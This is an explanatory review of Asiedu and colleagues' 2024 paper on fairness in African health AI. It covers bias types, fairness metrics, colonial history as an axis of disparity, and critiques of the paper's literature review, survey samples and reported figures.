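# Mercy Asiedu's "The Case for Globalizing Fairness" (2024): arguments, methods and evidence

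## The paper's argument, its authors and its publication

*The Case for Globalizing Fairness* is a 2024 study of what fairness should mean for artificial intelligence (AI) in African health care. Mercy Asiedu, Awa Dieng and eight co-authors, most of them at Google, reviewed the literature, surveyed members of the public in five African countries, and surveyed and interviewed experts. Most of the experts they interviewed thought colonial history affects the use of AI in former colonies today, but a little over half of the members of the public surveyed saw no connection between AI and colonialism.

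The paper belongs to algorithmic fairness, the study of how to define, measure and reduce unjust differences in how automated systems treat people. Asiedu and colleagues argue that this field grew up around American law and social divisions, and that researchers need to work out its categories again for each place where they use them.

### How a trained model can be biased

Most medical AI relies on machine learning, in which a program learns from records of past cases instead of following hand-written rules for tasks such as spotting a tumour or ranking patients by need. Developers collect the records, choose what the program should predict, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program (called a model) until its predictions fit the records. If the records leave some people out, or the developers choose the wrong thing to predict, the model's predictions will reflect that fault.

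The standard health example comes from the United States, where health systems use commercial programs to pick out patients with complex needs and give them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used program that scored each patient's risk by predicting the cost of their care. Cost is easy to find in a database, and by some measures of accuracy it looks like a good stand-in for illness. But American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients have poorer access to care. The program therefore scored Black patients too low, and at any given score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that fixing this would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for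 responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The same team later developed a corrected version that predicted risk more fairly and more accurately.

This could happen without anyone being prejudiced. In the terms of *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the target was need and the proxy was cost, and cost is a poor measure of need wherever groups have unequal access to care. The case fits what Asiedu and colleagues, following earlier taxonomies, call measurement bias. They list six other kinds. Representation bias arises when the training sample has too few people from some group, and evaluation bias when the test data does not resemble the people who will use the system. Historical bias arises when a model learns accurately from an unjust world, and aggregation bias when it applies one pattern to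 groups that differ. Learning bias comes from a modelling choice, such as pursuing overall accuracy at a smaller group's expense. Deployment bias comes from using a model for a job other than the one its developers intended.

To detect such failures, researchers compare a model's behaviour across groups. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ when the model selects a person for help, $Y=1$ when that person really needs it, and $A$ for the person's group. Statistical parity, as Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, defines it, requires the model to select the same proportion of each group:

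$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Equal opportunity concerns only the people who need help, and requires the model to find the same proportion of them in each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

A screening model that catches 80 of every 100 people with tuberculosis in the city and 60 of every 100 in the villages would fail the second test. To run that test, someone must first decide that city and village are worth comparing, and must have a record of who lives where. Neither formula specifies what $A$ should be, and most of the paper's argument is about who has been choosing it.

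### From American law to African clinics

Researchers have mostly set $A$ to race or gender. Asiedu and colleagues trace this choice to two doctrines in US discrimination law, disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) and disparate impact (applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more). According to Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, early work on algorithmic fairness dealt largely with American policing, predictions of reoffending, housing, loans and education, so it relied on statutes such as the Civil Rights Acts. They date attempts to turn that law into statistics back to the late 1960s.

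*Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper by six of the same authors, called the first popular metrics "intrinsically tied" to US anti-discrimination law. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a looser link, in which researchers borrow legal terms and reason by analogy. The looser version is easier to defend, since either formula above works just as well with caste in place of race. The default list of groups fits poorly outside the US, which is enough to support the 2024 paper's argument.

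Asiedu and colleagues write, as background and without documenting it, that most machine learning models start from problems framed in high-income countries and use those countries' resources and data. Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, one of their main sources, cites a figure that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, but that covers software of every kind. Birhane's health example is more telling, though it does not involve AI. A 2019 comparison by Eleanor Black and Robyn Richmond found that mammography, a success in rich countries, is not an effective way to cut breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there are younger, they arrive with advanced disease, and few treatments are available to them. Even a model that read mammograms perfectly would not change these conditions, and examination by hand serves these patients better.

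Poorer countries may then import such models from richer ones with little regulation. Asiedu and colleagues argue that, in global health, knowledge from rich countries already sets the standards for practice elsewhere, and they conclude that importing the models risks making this imbalance worse. They also see an opportunity for research partnerships to build tools for problems that matter locally as internet access and machine learning skills spread.

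So the categories have to be worked out again, even those that exist everywhere. Asiedu and colleagues argued in the workshop paper that a model that performs equally well across races in the United States may not do so elsewhere, because the causes of the disparities may differ. In the 2024 paper they use the term axis of disparity for any factor along which AI may serve people unequally, at any stage from the choice of problem to deployment. A fairness attribute is an axis that is relevant to data and model development, so that researchers can compare a model's performance across it. Some of their axes, such as colonial history, separate Africa from the West, and others are worldwide categories, such as gender, that they describe again for African conditions. The scheme resembles one that Shaily Bhatt and colleagues used in 2022 for language technology in India, with region and caste as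 the local axes.

### Whether colonial history matters in itself

Distributive justice concerns who gets which benefits and burdens. Kasirzadeh observes in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* that algorithmic fairness metrics typically rest on distributive ideals. Equal error rates, for example, are a way of sharing out a good evenly. Asiedu and colleagues share the complaint that this focus has pushed aside theories of social justice and non-Western ideas about right and wrong. They suggest that fairness in some settings may require attention to things that matter apart from any fair scheme of distribution, and that the legacy of colonialism may be one of them.

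The paper gives no example of this suggestion, but a hypothetical one makes it easier to judge. Suppose a London company trains a chest X-ray tool on scans from Nigerian hospitals and sells it to them, and the tool is equally accurate in Lagos and London. Comparing error rates would show no problem. Someone who thinks colonial history matters in itself could still object that Nigerians supplied the scans, had no say in which disease the company picked, and now depend on a firm in the country that used to rule them. A defender of distributive justice could answer that influence and independence are benefits too, and that a broad enough theory can count them. "The Case for Globalizing Fairness" does not address this reply, and leaves policy specialists to work out what colonial history would imply for the fair development of AI.

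This passage is also somewhat inconsistent with the paper's own definitions. Asiedu and colleagues define a fairness attribute as a point around which to measure differences in how well AI performs for Africa and for the West, and they propose colonial history as one. That makes colonialism another value of $A$, which is the distributive way of thinking they wanted to get beyond.

India shows more clearly what a different idea of justice would change. Sambasivan and colleagues contrast the distributive theory of the American philosopher John Rawls with the thought of B. R. Ambedkar, the leader of the movement against caste, who started from social justice for the oppressed. India's constitution provides for "reservations", quotas for marginalised communities that range from 30% to 80% depending on the policy. Nearly all of the 36 researchers, activists and lawyers the team interviewed brought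 up reservations as a possible technique for algorithmic fairness. The US Supreme Court has banned various quotas, so a developer who built one into a model would be following established policy in India but risking a lawsuit in the United States.

### The work it builds on

The idea of algorithmic colonialism comes from Birhane, who argues that governments drove the older colonialism with force, while corporations drive the new kind by controlling digital infrastructure and present their products as solutions to social problems. One of Birhane's examples is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa from satellite images. Facebook described this as creating knowledge and providing humanitarian aid, but Birhane saw a company giving itself authority over what counts as knowledge about Africans. Birhane criticizes a business model rather than AI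 as such, or even Western AI, and praises a Kenyan researcher's AI model for diagnosing disease in cassava plants.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, take a more theoretical approach. They use the term coloniality for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and look for them in three areas. Algorithmic oppression is the unjust subordination of one group to another through automated decisions. Algorithmic exploitation includes badly paid data labelling and testing unfinished systems where legal protection is weak. For example, Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tried its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, intending to use them later in the US and UK. Algorithmic dispossession is the concentration of power over rules and assets in a few hands. Mohamed and colleagues say this approach lets researchers move past North American and European frameworks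 of identity, an aim close to that of Asiedu's group, but warn that it can reduce the world to "the West and the rest".

The India study is the closest model for the African one. Sambasivan and colleagues proposed local axes, including caste, religion and class, but they held that adjusting a model's fairness to local groups can be window dressing when so much else differs. Half of Indians had no internet access at the time and were missing from the data. Women often borrowed phones, so a record that looked like one person could be several. Campaigns against facial recognition in the US had relied on public datasets, an inquisitive press and companies that responded to complaints, and Indian critics had much less of this support. If they are right, a better list of categories will not do much on its own. Asiedu and colleagues partly address this by having their axes cover the choice of problem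 and the deployment of a system as well as its data.

Asiedu and colleagues claim to add evidence of what experts and the African public think, which they say earlier papers on colonialism and AI had not gathered through qualitative research. The claim holds against Birhane and against Mohamed and colleagues, who argue from theory and published cases. The India team had already interviewed experts about fairness through a decolonial lens, but the African setting and asking the public were new.

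### Versions and authors

The project began with the workshop paper, which Asiedu and five colleagues presented in 2023 at a workshop on machine learning and global health at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. It contained a first version of the list of attributes but no survey or interviews, and they described it as early work. They planned next to analyse how machine learning models respond to the attributes, but the study that followed was based on people's opinions and included no tests of models.

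Iskandar Haykel, Negar Rostamzadeh, Stephen Pfohl and Chirag Nagpal joined as authors for the larger paper. Asiedu and colleagues posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 5 March 2024, with a second version on 11 March. The final version appeared at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms, held in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, from 29 to 31 October 2024. Google's page for *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* has a slightly different title and an abstract that gives 625 members of the public, while the arXiv and conference abstracts give 672. Much of that abstract's wording matches the 2023 workshop abstract, so it is probably an earlier draft.

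In a statement about their backgrounds, Asiedu and colleagues say that the two lead authors and three others are of African origin, three are of South Asian or Middle Eastern origin, and two are native to the United States. They write that their experience in Africa and other formerly colonised places shapes their work. They also say that eight of the ten work on machine learning fairness at "a USA-based corporation". The listed affiliations show that this is Google, including its DeepMind laboratory, though Haykel had left before publication. The other two authors were at Duke University and the research group Ghana NLP. Birhane names Google among the Western companies that control much of Africa's digital infrastructure, so most of the authors were studying a criticism that applies to their own employer. They excluded anyone affiliated with the company from taking part as an expert.

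## The literature review and the recommendations drawn from it

Before asking anyone's opinion, Asiedu and colleagues drew up a list of sixteen axes of disparity through a scoping review, a literature review that maps what people have written on a broad question. Four of the axes describe a country and twelve describe a person. They marked whether each axis is sensitive and whether people have usually recorded or used it in the past.

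| | Usually recorded or used | Obtainable, but not usually recorded or used |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Country of origin and of residence; official language | Colonial history; national income level |
| Person, sensitive | Age; gender; disability; literacy and education; socio-economic status; ethnic language | Race; ethnicity; religion; skin tone; sexual orientation |
| Person, not sensitive | Rural or urban location | None |

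Race, the usual choice in American research, is in the right-hand column because African health questionnaires do not normally ask for it. To compare a model's accuracy across races, religions or ethnic groups, a developer would first have to collect information that some patients have good reason to withhold. Sexual orientation is the hardest case. According to figures the paper cites, 32 African countries criminalise homosexuality and three of them can punish it with death. Recording it in a patient's file could endanger the patient, so the paper's label for this column, "accessible", seems optimistic.

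The text of the paper divides the axes differently. Colonial history, national income level and country of origin separate Africa from the West, and Asiedu and colleagues define these as disparities that "primarily impact Africa". The other axes are worldwide categories. Under gender, for example, they point to household and childcare duties that reduce African women's access to basic health services. The definition of the first group fits low national income well, since 24 of the 28 low-income countries in APHN's *2023 World Bank Income levels* (2023), a copy of the World Bank's lists, are African. It fits colonial history less well, because India and most of Latin America were also colonized.

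### How the review was done

PRISMA, a group that publishes checklists for literature reviews, issued a reporting standard for scoping reviews in 2018 (PRISMA-ScR), with 20 essential items and 2 optional ones. According to the copy in JBI's *Appendix 10.2 PRISMA ScR Extension Fillable Checklist*, authors should state which sources were eligible, which databases they searched and when, and how they chose what to include. They should also print at least one full search so that others can repeat it, and report how many sources they screened and kept. Asiedu and colleagues report none of this. Their paper lists 106 references without separating the ones they found through the review from the rest.

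Tapera and Mgutshini (2026) followed the standard in a more recent review on a similar subject, *Between the hype and harm*, which examined how AI affects health equity for marginalised people in Sub-Saharan Africa. They searched PubMed, Web of Science and Scopus, listed their search terms, and found 2,229 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 1,588, assessed 63 in full and kept 23.

Without the missing details, a reader cannot tell whether a category is absent from the sixteen axes because nobody has written about it or because nobody looked. This does not make the axes wrong, and most of them are familiar from public health. Asiedu and colleagues had already published nearly the same axes, often in the same words, in the 2023 workshop paper, where they did not call the work a scoping review.

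Asiedu and her coauthors dropped one of the workshop paper's categories, health-specific attributes, from the later version without explaining why. It included genetics, existing illnesses and late diagnosis. A cervix photographed for cancer screening may look different if the patient also has HIV, and that difference seems more likely than the patient's religion to cause errors in a diagnostic model. The review states no rule for including an axis, so it is best read as a list that specialists compiled, with references to support each entry.

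Asiedu and colleagues also write that Africa has 24 low-income countries, 17 lower-middle-income, 6 upper-middle-income and 1 high-income. These add up to 48, but Africa has 54 countries. They probably counted the World Bank's Sub-Saharan Africa region, which currently has 48 members, instead of the continent. The World Bank groups Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia with the Middle East. The error does little harm to the argument. APHN puts Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt and Tunisia in the lower-middle group, so at least 45 of the 54 countries (83%) were in the two poorest groups, close to the paper's 85%. But the count leaves out North Africa, even though the paper names the divide between North and sub-Saharan Africa as one of the continent's disparities.

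Asiedu and colleagues have even weaker support for their other figure, that 40% of people on the continent bleach their skin. They cite *Prevalence of skin bleaching and its associated factors among young adults*, a 2022 study by Mubarick Asumah and colleagues. That study surveyed 319 people aged 17 to 30 in one district of northern Ghana, and 26.3% said they had used bleaching products. It has no 40% figure for Africa, and the nearest it has is 40.4%, from earlier research in the Ghanaian city of Kumasi. Sagoe, Pallesen and colleagues (2019), in *The global prevalence and correlates of skin bleaching*, pooled 68 studies and estimated that 27.1% of people in Africa had ever bleached their skin.

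Asiedu and colleagues also attribute bleaching to the status that lighter skin brings. *A preliminary study of skin bleaching and factors associated with skin bleaching* (Nyoni-Kachambwa, Naravage and colleagues, 2021), an online survey of 260 women in Zimbabwe, gives this some support. The main reason these women gave was smooth and healthy skin, but some mentioned marriage and good jobs. In the Ghanaian survey, 97.6% of users named beauty and healthy skin as a reason for bleaching, and only 9.5% named better jobs.

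### From a social fact to a biased model

An axis is useful to a developer if it leads to a specific fault in a specific tool. The paper's axes vary in how well they do this, as four of them show.

Asiedu and colleagues connect colonial history with six of the seven types of bias, all except aggregation bias, but they comment on only one, learning bias. To avoid it, they write, developers should judge a model by its effect on health as well as its accuracy. Readers have to piece together the rest of the link between colonial history and bias from other parts of the two papers. In the workshop paper, they link colonial rule to low national income today. Poor governments can pay for little research, so projects follow the wishes of foreign funders, whose choice of disease determines which data get collected.

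Suppose funders have paid for twenty years of HIV records in a country, but nobody has paid for records of high blood pressure. Developers then use the existing records to train a model that predicts who will need hospital care. The records would include few people at risk of a stroke, which is representation bias, and the model would often miss them. If the test records came from the same HIV clinics, the developers would not notice these errors, which is evaluation bias. Colonial history could plausibly lead to this outcome, but income and funding explain each step, and a developer could examine those directly.

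Race transfers badly for a different reason. In American research it stands for a social division produced by slavery and its aftermath, but about 80% of Africans are Black, and most identify by nationality or ethnic group. In a typical Ghanaian hospital, nearly every patient would have the same value of $A$, the group variable in the fairness formulas, so a comparison by race would find no disparity even if the model served some ethnic groups badly. Treating "Black" as one medical category would be just as mistaken. Africa has more than 3,000 ethnic groups and more genetic diversity than any other continent, so a risk score fitted to Black Americans would apply one pattern to very different people. Asiedu and colleagues named this problem, aggregation bias, in the workshop paper's discussion of race but left it out of the corresponding passage in 2024.

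Race still matters in some places, such as South Africa, where Black and white citizens have very unequal access to care. Elsewhere ethnicity is the natural replacement, but there are thousands of ethnic groups, and many will have too few sick patients in any dataset for a reliable comparison.

It is easier to see how language could lead to bias. Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, but schools and workplaces rely on a few, such as English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. Patients who speak other languages already have trouble in clinics, and the workshop paper cites 2006 research on Xhosa-speaking patients at a South African children's hospital. Speech recognition software, which doctors use to dictate notes, may add to this trouble if its training recordings contain little pidgin or few local accents. This is another example of representation bias, and a test on standard English would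 miss it. Using the software to record patients as well as doctors could also cause deployment bias, because the developers built it for doctors.

Of the four, skin tone most clearly shows how bias can enter a model. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and it is less accurate on dark skin. If it overstates the oxygen level, a model that ranks patients by urgency will place a dark-skinned patient too low, even if its developers made no other mistake. This is measurement bias, because the number was wrong before the model received it. Skin-disease classifiers can fail through representation bias, because the same disease looks different on light and dark skin and the training photographs may show mostly light skin. The workshop paper also mentions the attitudes of medical staff. If they gave lighter-skinned patients better care, a model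 that learned accurately from their decisions would repeat the preference, which is historical bias. All three biases can occur regardless of how common skin bleaching is.

### Measuring colonial history

A developer can sort patients by skin tone and count the model's errors in each group. Colonial history usually does not allow this. Suppose a Kenyan hospital network tests a model for diabetic eye disease on 200 people who have the disease, 100 from cities and 100 from villages. The model detects 90 of the urban patients and 70 of the rural ones. These are its true positive rates, the proportions of sick people it finds, and the gap between them is 20 percentage points:

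$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{urban}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{rural}) = 0.90 - 0.70 = 0.20$$

The model therefore fails the test of equal opportunity. Now let $A$ be the colonial history of the patient's country. All 200 patients live in a former British colony, so $A$ is the same for all of them. The model has a single true positive rate, 160 out of 200 or 80%, and no second group to compare it with. National income level and official language also give only one group whenever the data come from one country.

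Adding a second country gives a result that is hard to interpret. If the model found 90% of the sick patients in Ethiopia, the ten-point gap might reflect colonial history, but it might equally reflect the cameras, the stage of the disease or the training of the staff. The workshop paper lists Ethiopia and Liberia as the only African countries that Europeans did not colonise, and with only two such countries, nobody could separate these causes with much confidence. Grouping countries by the power that colonised them would give more variety. Colonial history even varies within Cameroon, which Britain and France divided, though its effects there would be hard to separate from those of language.

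Asiedu and colleagues can defend colonial history as an axis of disparity because their definition of an axis also covers the choice of problem and deployment, where nobody needs an error rate. At those stages, a team can ask who chose the disease, who will own the model and who can withdraw it, and colonial history is a good reason to ask. However, they also propose it as a fairness attribute, a narrower term that they reserve for data and model development, and their table does not show which of the sixteen axes are fairness attributes. They leave it to future work to build the attributes into existing methods for reducing bias.

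### What health data there is

Even comparing urban and rural patients requires data on rural patients, which is often missing. Asiedu and colleagues review the main types of health data and find a different obstacle in each. Most patient records in Africa are still on paper because hospitals lack the equipment to keep digital ones. This problem is worst in poor countries and rural areas, which makes it hardest to test a model on the people most at risk from a bad one.

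Machine learning has shown the most promise in medical imaging, but scanners are expensive to buy and maintain, and hospitals that have them are mostly in cities. Image quality varies, so models from rich countries often perform poorly. Retraining them is difficult because hospitals may not store the images digitally or link them to the patient's other records. Sub-Saharan Africa also has the lowest rate of accredited clinical laboratories. Rural patients may have to travel to a city for a test and, according to the workshop paper, typically carry the result back to the clinic themselves.

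Surveys are the main exception to this scarcity. The Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme of the American aid agency USAID, are among the largest health datasets from the continent and track diseases over time by region and population group. But people misreport information about themselves, and some groups respond less often. The workshop paper describes correcting such errors in machine learning as underexplored, because most medical models use data from clinics.

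The language problems described above affect written notes and recorded speech, and the problem with dark skin affects optical sensors. The mismatch is largest in genomic and related molecular data, where Africa supplies about 1% of the data in the databases despite its genetic diversity. Research networks such as H3Africa, a consortium that studies heredity and health in Africa, are adding more, but much of the new data lacks labels or a link to the patient's medical history.

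### The four recommendations

Asiedu and colleagues put changes to health systems first, beginning with universal access to basic care and more investment. They then give four recommendations about machine learning itself.

"The Case for Globalizing Fairness" first recommends that researchers, policymakers and other specialists work together to define fairness locally. One reason is that popular definitions of fairness can conflict when a disease is more common in one group than another, so someone has to choose between them. Another is that pursuing a purely mathematical target can make things worse. In the Kenyan example, a developer could close the 20-point gap by degrading the model until it missed 30 of every 100 sick patients in the city too, which would not help rural patients.

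Asiedu and colleagues add that the criteria should accord with "local laws and beliefs". This can conflict with their own list of axes, which includes sexual orientation. Where homosexuality is a crime, a developer who followed the law could not also treat sexual orientation as a ground for equal care. They do not discuss what should happen in such cases.

Asiedu and colleagues also want affected communities to help choose research problems, because outside organisations otherwise decide which diseases researchers study and which data they collect. Birhane's mammography example shows the kind of mistake that early consultation might prevent. Asiedu and colleagues do not say who should decide when a health ministry, a funder and a community disagree.

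The third recommendation is to expect mistrust of technology from former colonial powers and to plan for it when introducing a tool. Asiedu and colleagues infer this mistrust from their expert interviews, call it a bias and discuss it as an obstacle to adoption. Yet their last recommendation gives patients a sound reason for it, since imported models may well be less accurate for them.

Asiedu and colleagues recommend caution with pretrained models, which developers train on a large general dataset and then fine-tune on a smaller local one. This method is attractive where data and computing power are scarce, but a model that was fair in one population may not stay fair in another, because the patients differ. The workshop paper explains this more fully and describes three kinds of shift. In a demographic shift, the mix of groups changes, as when a developer takes a model from a racially mixed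 American city to Ghana. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, because skin is darker or patients arrive with more advanced disease. In a label shift, the outcomes change, because some diseases are common in Africa and rare in the training data. Correcting a model for bias during training does not guarantee that it will still be fair after fine-tuning or deployment.

Later work supports the warning but also shows that foreign models can help. Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav (2026), in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, report that pneumonia algorithms from rich countries miss cases in sub-Saharan Africa because they do not account for patients who also have malaria. They also describe a trial in Nairobi clinics of an AI assistant for clinicians that relied on OpenAI's technology. Over nearly 40,000 patient visits, the assistant reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment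 errors by 13%. Kakraba and colleagues criticize the project because Kenya gained no ownership or control of the model, so they had little reason to overstate the benefits.

The Nairobi trial gives good reason to test imported models locally instead of avoiding them, which is compatible with what Asiedu and colleagues recommend. It does not settle their worry about fairness, because both figures are averages. Errors could fall by 16% overall without falling for patients who speak a minority language. Checking this would take more field studies that report results for each group, and there are few field studies of any kind. Only four of the 23 sources that Tapera and Mgutshini kept were empirical.

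## The two surveys on what would make health AI biased

Asiedu's team then surveyed 672 members of the public and several dozen experts about whether the axes on its list would make health AI work unequally. Most experts expected every axis to matter, while most public respondents expected no difference for themselves. But the two groups answered different questions, and the public survey screened out many of the people the experts were most worried about.

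### The public survey

Asiedu and colleagues describe this survey briefly. *Nteasee*, a companion paper on attitudes to health AI in Africa by Asiedu, Haykel and colleagues (2024), describes it more fully. The numbers of respondents by country, sex and age are the same in both papers, so both evidently use the same survey.

The survey company GutCheck ran the survey online, in English, from 14 to 21 November 2023. It recruited 169 people in Nigeria, 128 in South Africa and 125 each in Kenya, Ghana and Rwanda. Respondents had to be adults with at least a secondary-school diploma. They also had to say that they read complex technical English "very well" and were at least somewhat familiar with AI. The survey took half an hour on average. Automated checks screened for people who rushed or gave the same answer on every row, and staff read the written answers and removed gibberish, very short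 replies and duplicates.

These rules produced an unusual sample. About 70% had a university degree, 87% were under 40 and 54% had already used AI. Four of the five countries are former British colonies, and the fifth, Rwanda, was under German and then Belgian rule, so the survey left out former French and Portuguese colonies and countries that were never colonised.

Asiedu and colleagues chose the sample sizes to give a margin of error of 7 to 8 percentage points in each country and 3 to 4 overall, at 95% confidence. For an answer that half of a random sample gives, the margin with 125 people is slightly larger than that:

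$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{125}} \approx 0.088$$

The bigger problem is that the formula requires a random sample. GutCheck surveyed people it could reach online who passed the screening, and a margin of error does not account for how they differ from other Kenyans or Ghanaians.

### The experts, and how many there were

The team looked for experts through online fliers and word of mouth, seeking machine learning researchers, public health specialists, health equity activists, digital health entrepreneurs and policymakers whose work concerned Africa. In *Nteasee*, Asiedu and colleagues describe what appears to be the same recruitment drive, from October 2023 to January 2024. They advertised through their own networks, AI group chats and LinkedIn, and 445 people signed up. The team then short-listed candidates in five rounds, favouring long experience, residence in Africa and a balance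 of professions.

According to the text of the 2024 paper, 57 experts filled out the questionnaire, but its table of participants covers only 50 and matches the table in *Nteasee* for the 50 experts interviewed there. The 50 cannot be a subset of the 57, because Asiedu and colleagues gave the ages of all 57 in the March 2024 preprint, and only six of them (10.5%) were in their twenties, compared with eleven in the later table. The team probably put the *Nteasee* table into the final version by mistake, in which case its ages and sexes describe a different group from the one that rated the axes.

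The number of interviews also differs between sections, with 28 in the methods and 30 in the abstract and conclusion. The preprint has 28 throughout, and the answers about colonialism in the final paper also add up to 28, so 28 is probably correct.

Asiedu and colleagues give five years in a relevant field as a condition for taking part, but in the *Nteasee* table, eight of the 50 experts had one or two years of experience and another eight had three to five. According to the companion paper, the team prioritised long experience, which fits these numbers better than a strict minimum does.

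Of the 50 people in the *Nteasee* table, 12 worked in AI or machine learning, 12 were doctors, 7 worked in public health and 19 worked in other areas of digital health. None described themselves as specialists in responsible AI. If the 57 experts who gave the ratings had similar backgrounds, their ratings are probably better evidence of where African health care is unequal than of which inequalities a model would pick up.

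### How the two groups rated the axes

The experts rated how likely each axis was to make a health AI tool perform differently for different groups of people in Africa. Depending on the axis, between 52% and 90% of them chose "very likely" or "extremely likely", and none rated any axis "unlikely". That much agreement is surprising for such a long list. The questionnaire apparently didn't include an axis with no plausible connection to bias, such as month of birth, to test whether the experts would reject it. They did, however, find some axes much more convincing than others.

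For each axis, members of the public said whether they expected a health AI tool to perform better for them than for others, worse, or the same, or whether the axis was irrelevant. Between 18% and 36%, depending on the axis, expected it to perform better or worse for them. Few called any axis irrelevant, so the most common answer was "the same".

The table shows which axes ranked highest. The last column gives the four axes that Asiedu and colleagues say in *Nteasee* drew the most "worse for me" answers.

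| Axis | Experts' top five | Public's top five for any difference | Public's most frequent "worse for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy and education | Yes | Yes | |
| National income level | Yes | Yes | |
| Rural or urban location | Yes | Yes | |
| Language | Yes | | |
| Race | Yes | | Yes |
| Disability | | Yes | |
| Country of residence | | Yes | Yes |
| Country of birth | | | Yes |
| Colonial history | | | Yes |

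The public's top five counts both respondents who expected AI to work better for them and those who expected it to work worse. Literacy and education came first mainly because 32% of these well-educated respondents expected AI to work better for them. No more than 36% expected a difference on any axis, so only about 4% can have expected AI to work worse for them because of their education.

Both groups rated religion and sexual orientation lowest, although at least 52% of experts still thought a difference very or extremely likely for each. The public's low figure for sexual orientation is hard to interpret because most respondents were presumably heterosexual and had no reason to expect worse treatment on that ground, whatever they thought would happen to gay patients. Religion could also matter in a way the rating did not measure. A clinical officer in Kenya told the team that religious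 communities would resist AI in health care, which would affect who used a tool even if it was equally accurate for everyone.

South Africans were the most likely to say that AI would perform worse for them. Asiedu and colleagues suggest this may be because the country is more racially diverse and Black South Africans lived under apartheid so recently. The explanation is plausible, but they give no percentages for it. They recorded respondents' race, so they could have checked whether Black South Africans accounted for the result, although a comparison by race might not have shown much with only 128 South Africans in the survey.

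### The three axes in the abstract

In their abstract, Asiedu and colleagues single out colonial history, country of origin and national income level as the axes that participants believed would make an AI system biased. National income level is among the top five in both survey groups, but colonial history and country of birth are in neither group's top five. Literacy, which came first in both groups, is missing from the abstract.

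The claim makes more sense as a summary of the "worse for me" answers. On Google's page for the study, Asiedu and colleagues put an almost identical sentence right after the results of the public survey, so the "participants" in it are probably the public. *Nteasee* reports that colonial history was the axis most likely to make respondents expect worse performance, and that country of birth, race and country of residence were also among the highest. The abstract leaves out race and country of residence but includes national income level, which is not one of those four. The "worse for me" answers therefore support two of the abstract's three axes well, but the choice of the third looks arbitrary.

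The abstract also makes the belief sound more common than it was. At most 36% of the public expected any one axis to make a difference to them, so only a minority expected colonial history to make AI worse for them. Most experts thought colonial history was very or extremely likely to matter, but most also thought this of every other axis.

Colonial history ranked high among the public's fears, even though a little over half of the same people saw no connection between AI and colonialism when asked directly. Some may have chosen it with poverty or weak health systems in mind, but the survey had no question about their reasons.

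### Whether the experts and the public disagree

Asiedu and colleagues write that the public's answers "conflicted with" those of the experts. This is doubtful because the questions were worded differently. The experts were asked about "groups or sub-groups of people in Africa", while members of the public were asked about themselves.

Suppose a chatbot gives sound medical advice to 90 of every 100 people who finished secondary school and to 60 of every 100 who did not. An expert who is asked whether education affects its performance should say yes. A graduate in Nairobi who is asked whether the chatbot would work worse for her should say no, or "the same" if she compares herself with her colleagues. A survey of only such graduates could therefore report no disadvantage despite the 30-point gap.

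To take part in the survey, people needed a diploma, good English and internet access. Literacy, language and rural location were all among the experts' top five sources of bias, so the screening excluded many of the people for whom the experts expected AI to work badly. The 32% who thought their education would help them were arguably agreeing with the experts, because a tool that works better for educated people works worse for people with less education.

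It is also unclear who the "others" in the public's question were. A Kenyan has the same colonial history as other Kenyans, so she could expect it to make AI worse for her only if she was comparing herself with people in another country. For rural location, she would more naturally think of other Kenyans. Asiedu and colleagues explain the "better" answers in a note, saying that respondents were better off than others in their country. That works for education but not for colonial history or national income level. If respondents compared themselves with different people from row to row, the ranking of the rows is less informative than it seems.

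One question, the same in both surveys, asked respondents which groups of people a health AI tool in Africa would perform differently for, including groups they did not belong to. The public's answers that Asiedu and colleagues quote sound much like the experts'. A Nigerian man named people with low literacy, speakers of minority languages, people in rural areas and people with disabilities. A Ghanaian man thought AI might work differently for Africans in general and worse still for those in remote places. But the team shows the public's answers only as a word cloud and a few quotations. Respondents could also look back at the list of axes while they wrote, which would have made the answers more alike. Even so, counting how often the experts and the public mentioned each axis would have been a fairer comparison than the ratings.

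### Opinions about bias and evidence of bias

Respondents in both surveys answered questions about "an AI tool for health", but neither survey tested one. The phrase could mean a chatbot, an X-ray reader or a program that ranks patients by urgency, and the axes that matter would differ between them. For example, skin tone could affect a program that uses pulse oximeter readings but should make little difference to one that transcribes speech. Two experts thinking of different tools could therefore give opposite ratings and both be right.

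Asiedu and colleagues say the surveys support their axes, and they write in their conclusion that the aim was to "validate their relevance". The ratings show that people who know African health care find the axes plausible, but they cannot show whether a particular model is less accurate for rural patients, or by how much. By contrast, researchers compared the American program's scores with patients' health records and found that it underestimated Black patients' needs. In *Nteasee*, Asiedu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the surveys and call for real-world evidence on how the axes relate to health AI.

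Asiedu and colleagues write that the technical questions and the need for English excluded a large part of the population, especially people with low literacy and people in rural areas, who would be the most marginalised. An online survey would also have missed many poor people. In future, they plan to use more languages and spoken questions, and to interview members of the public as well as experts.

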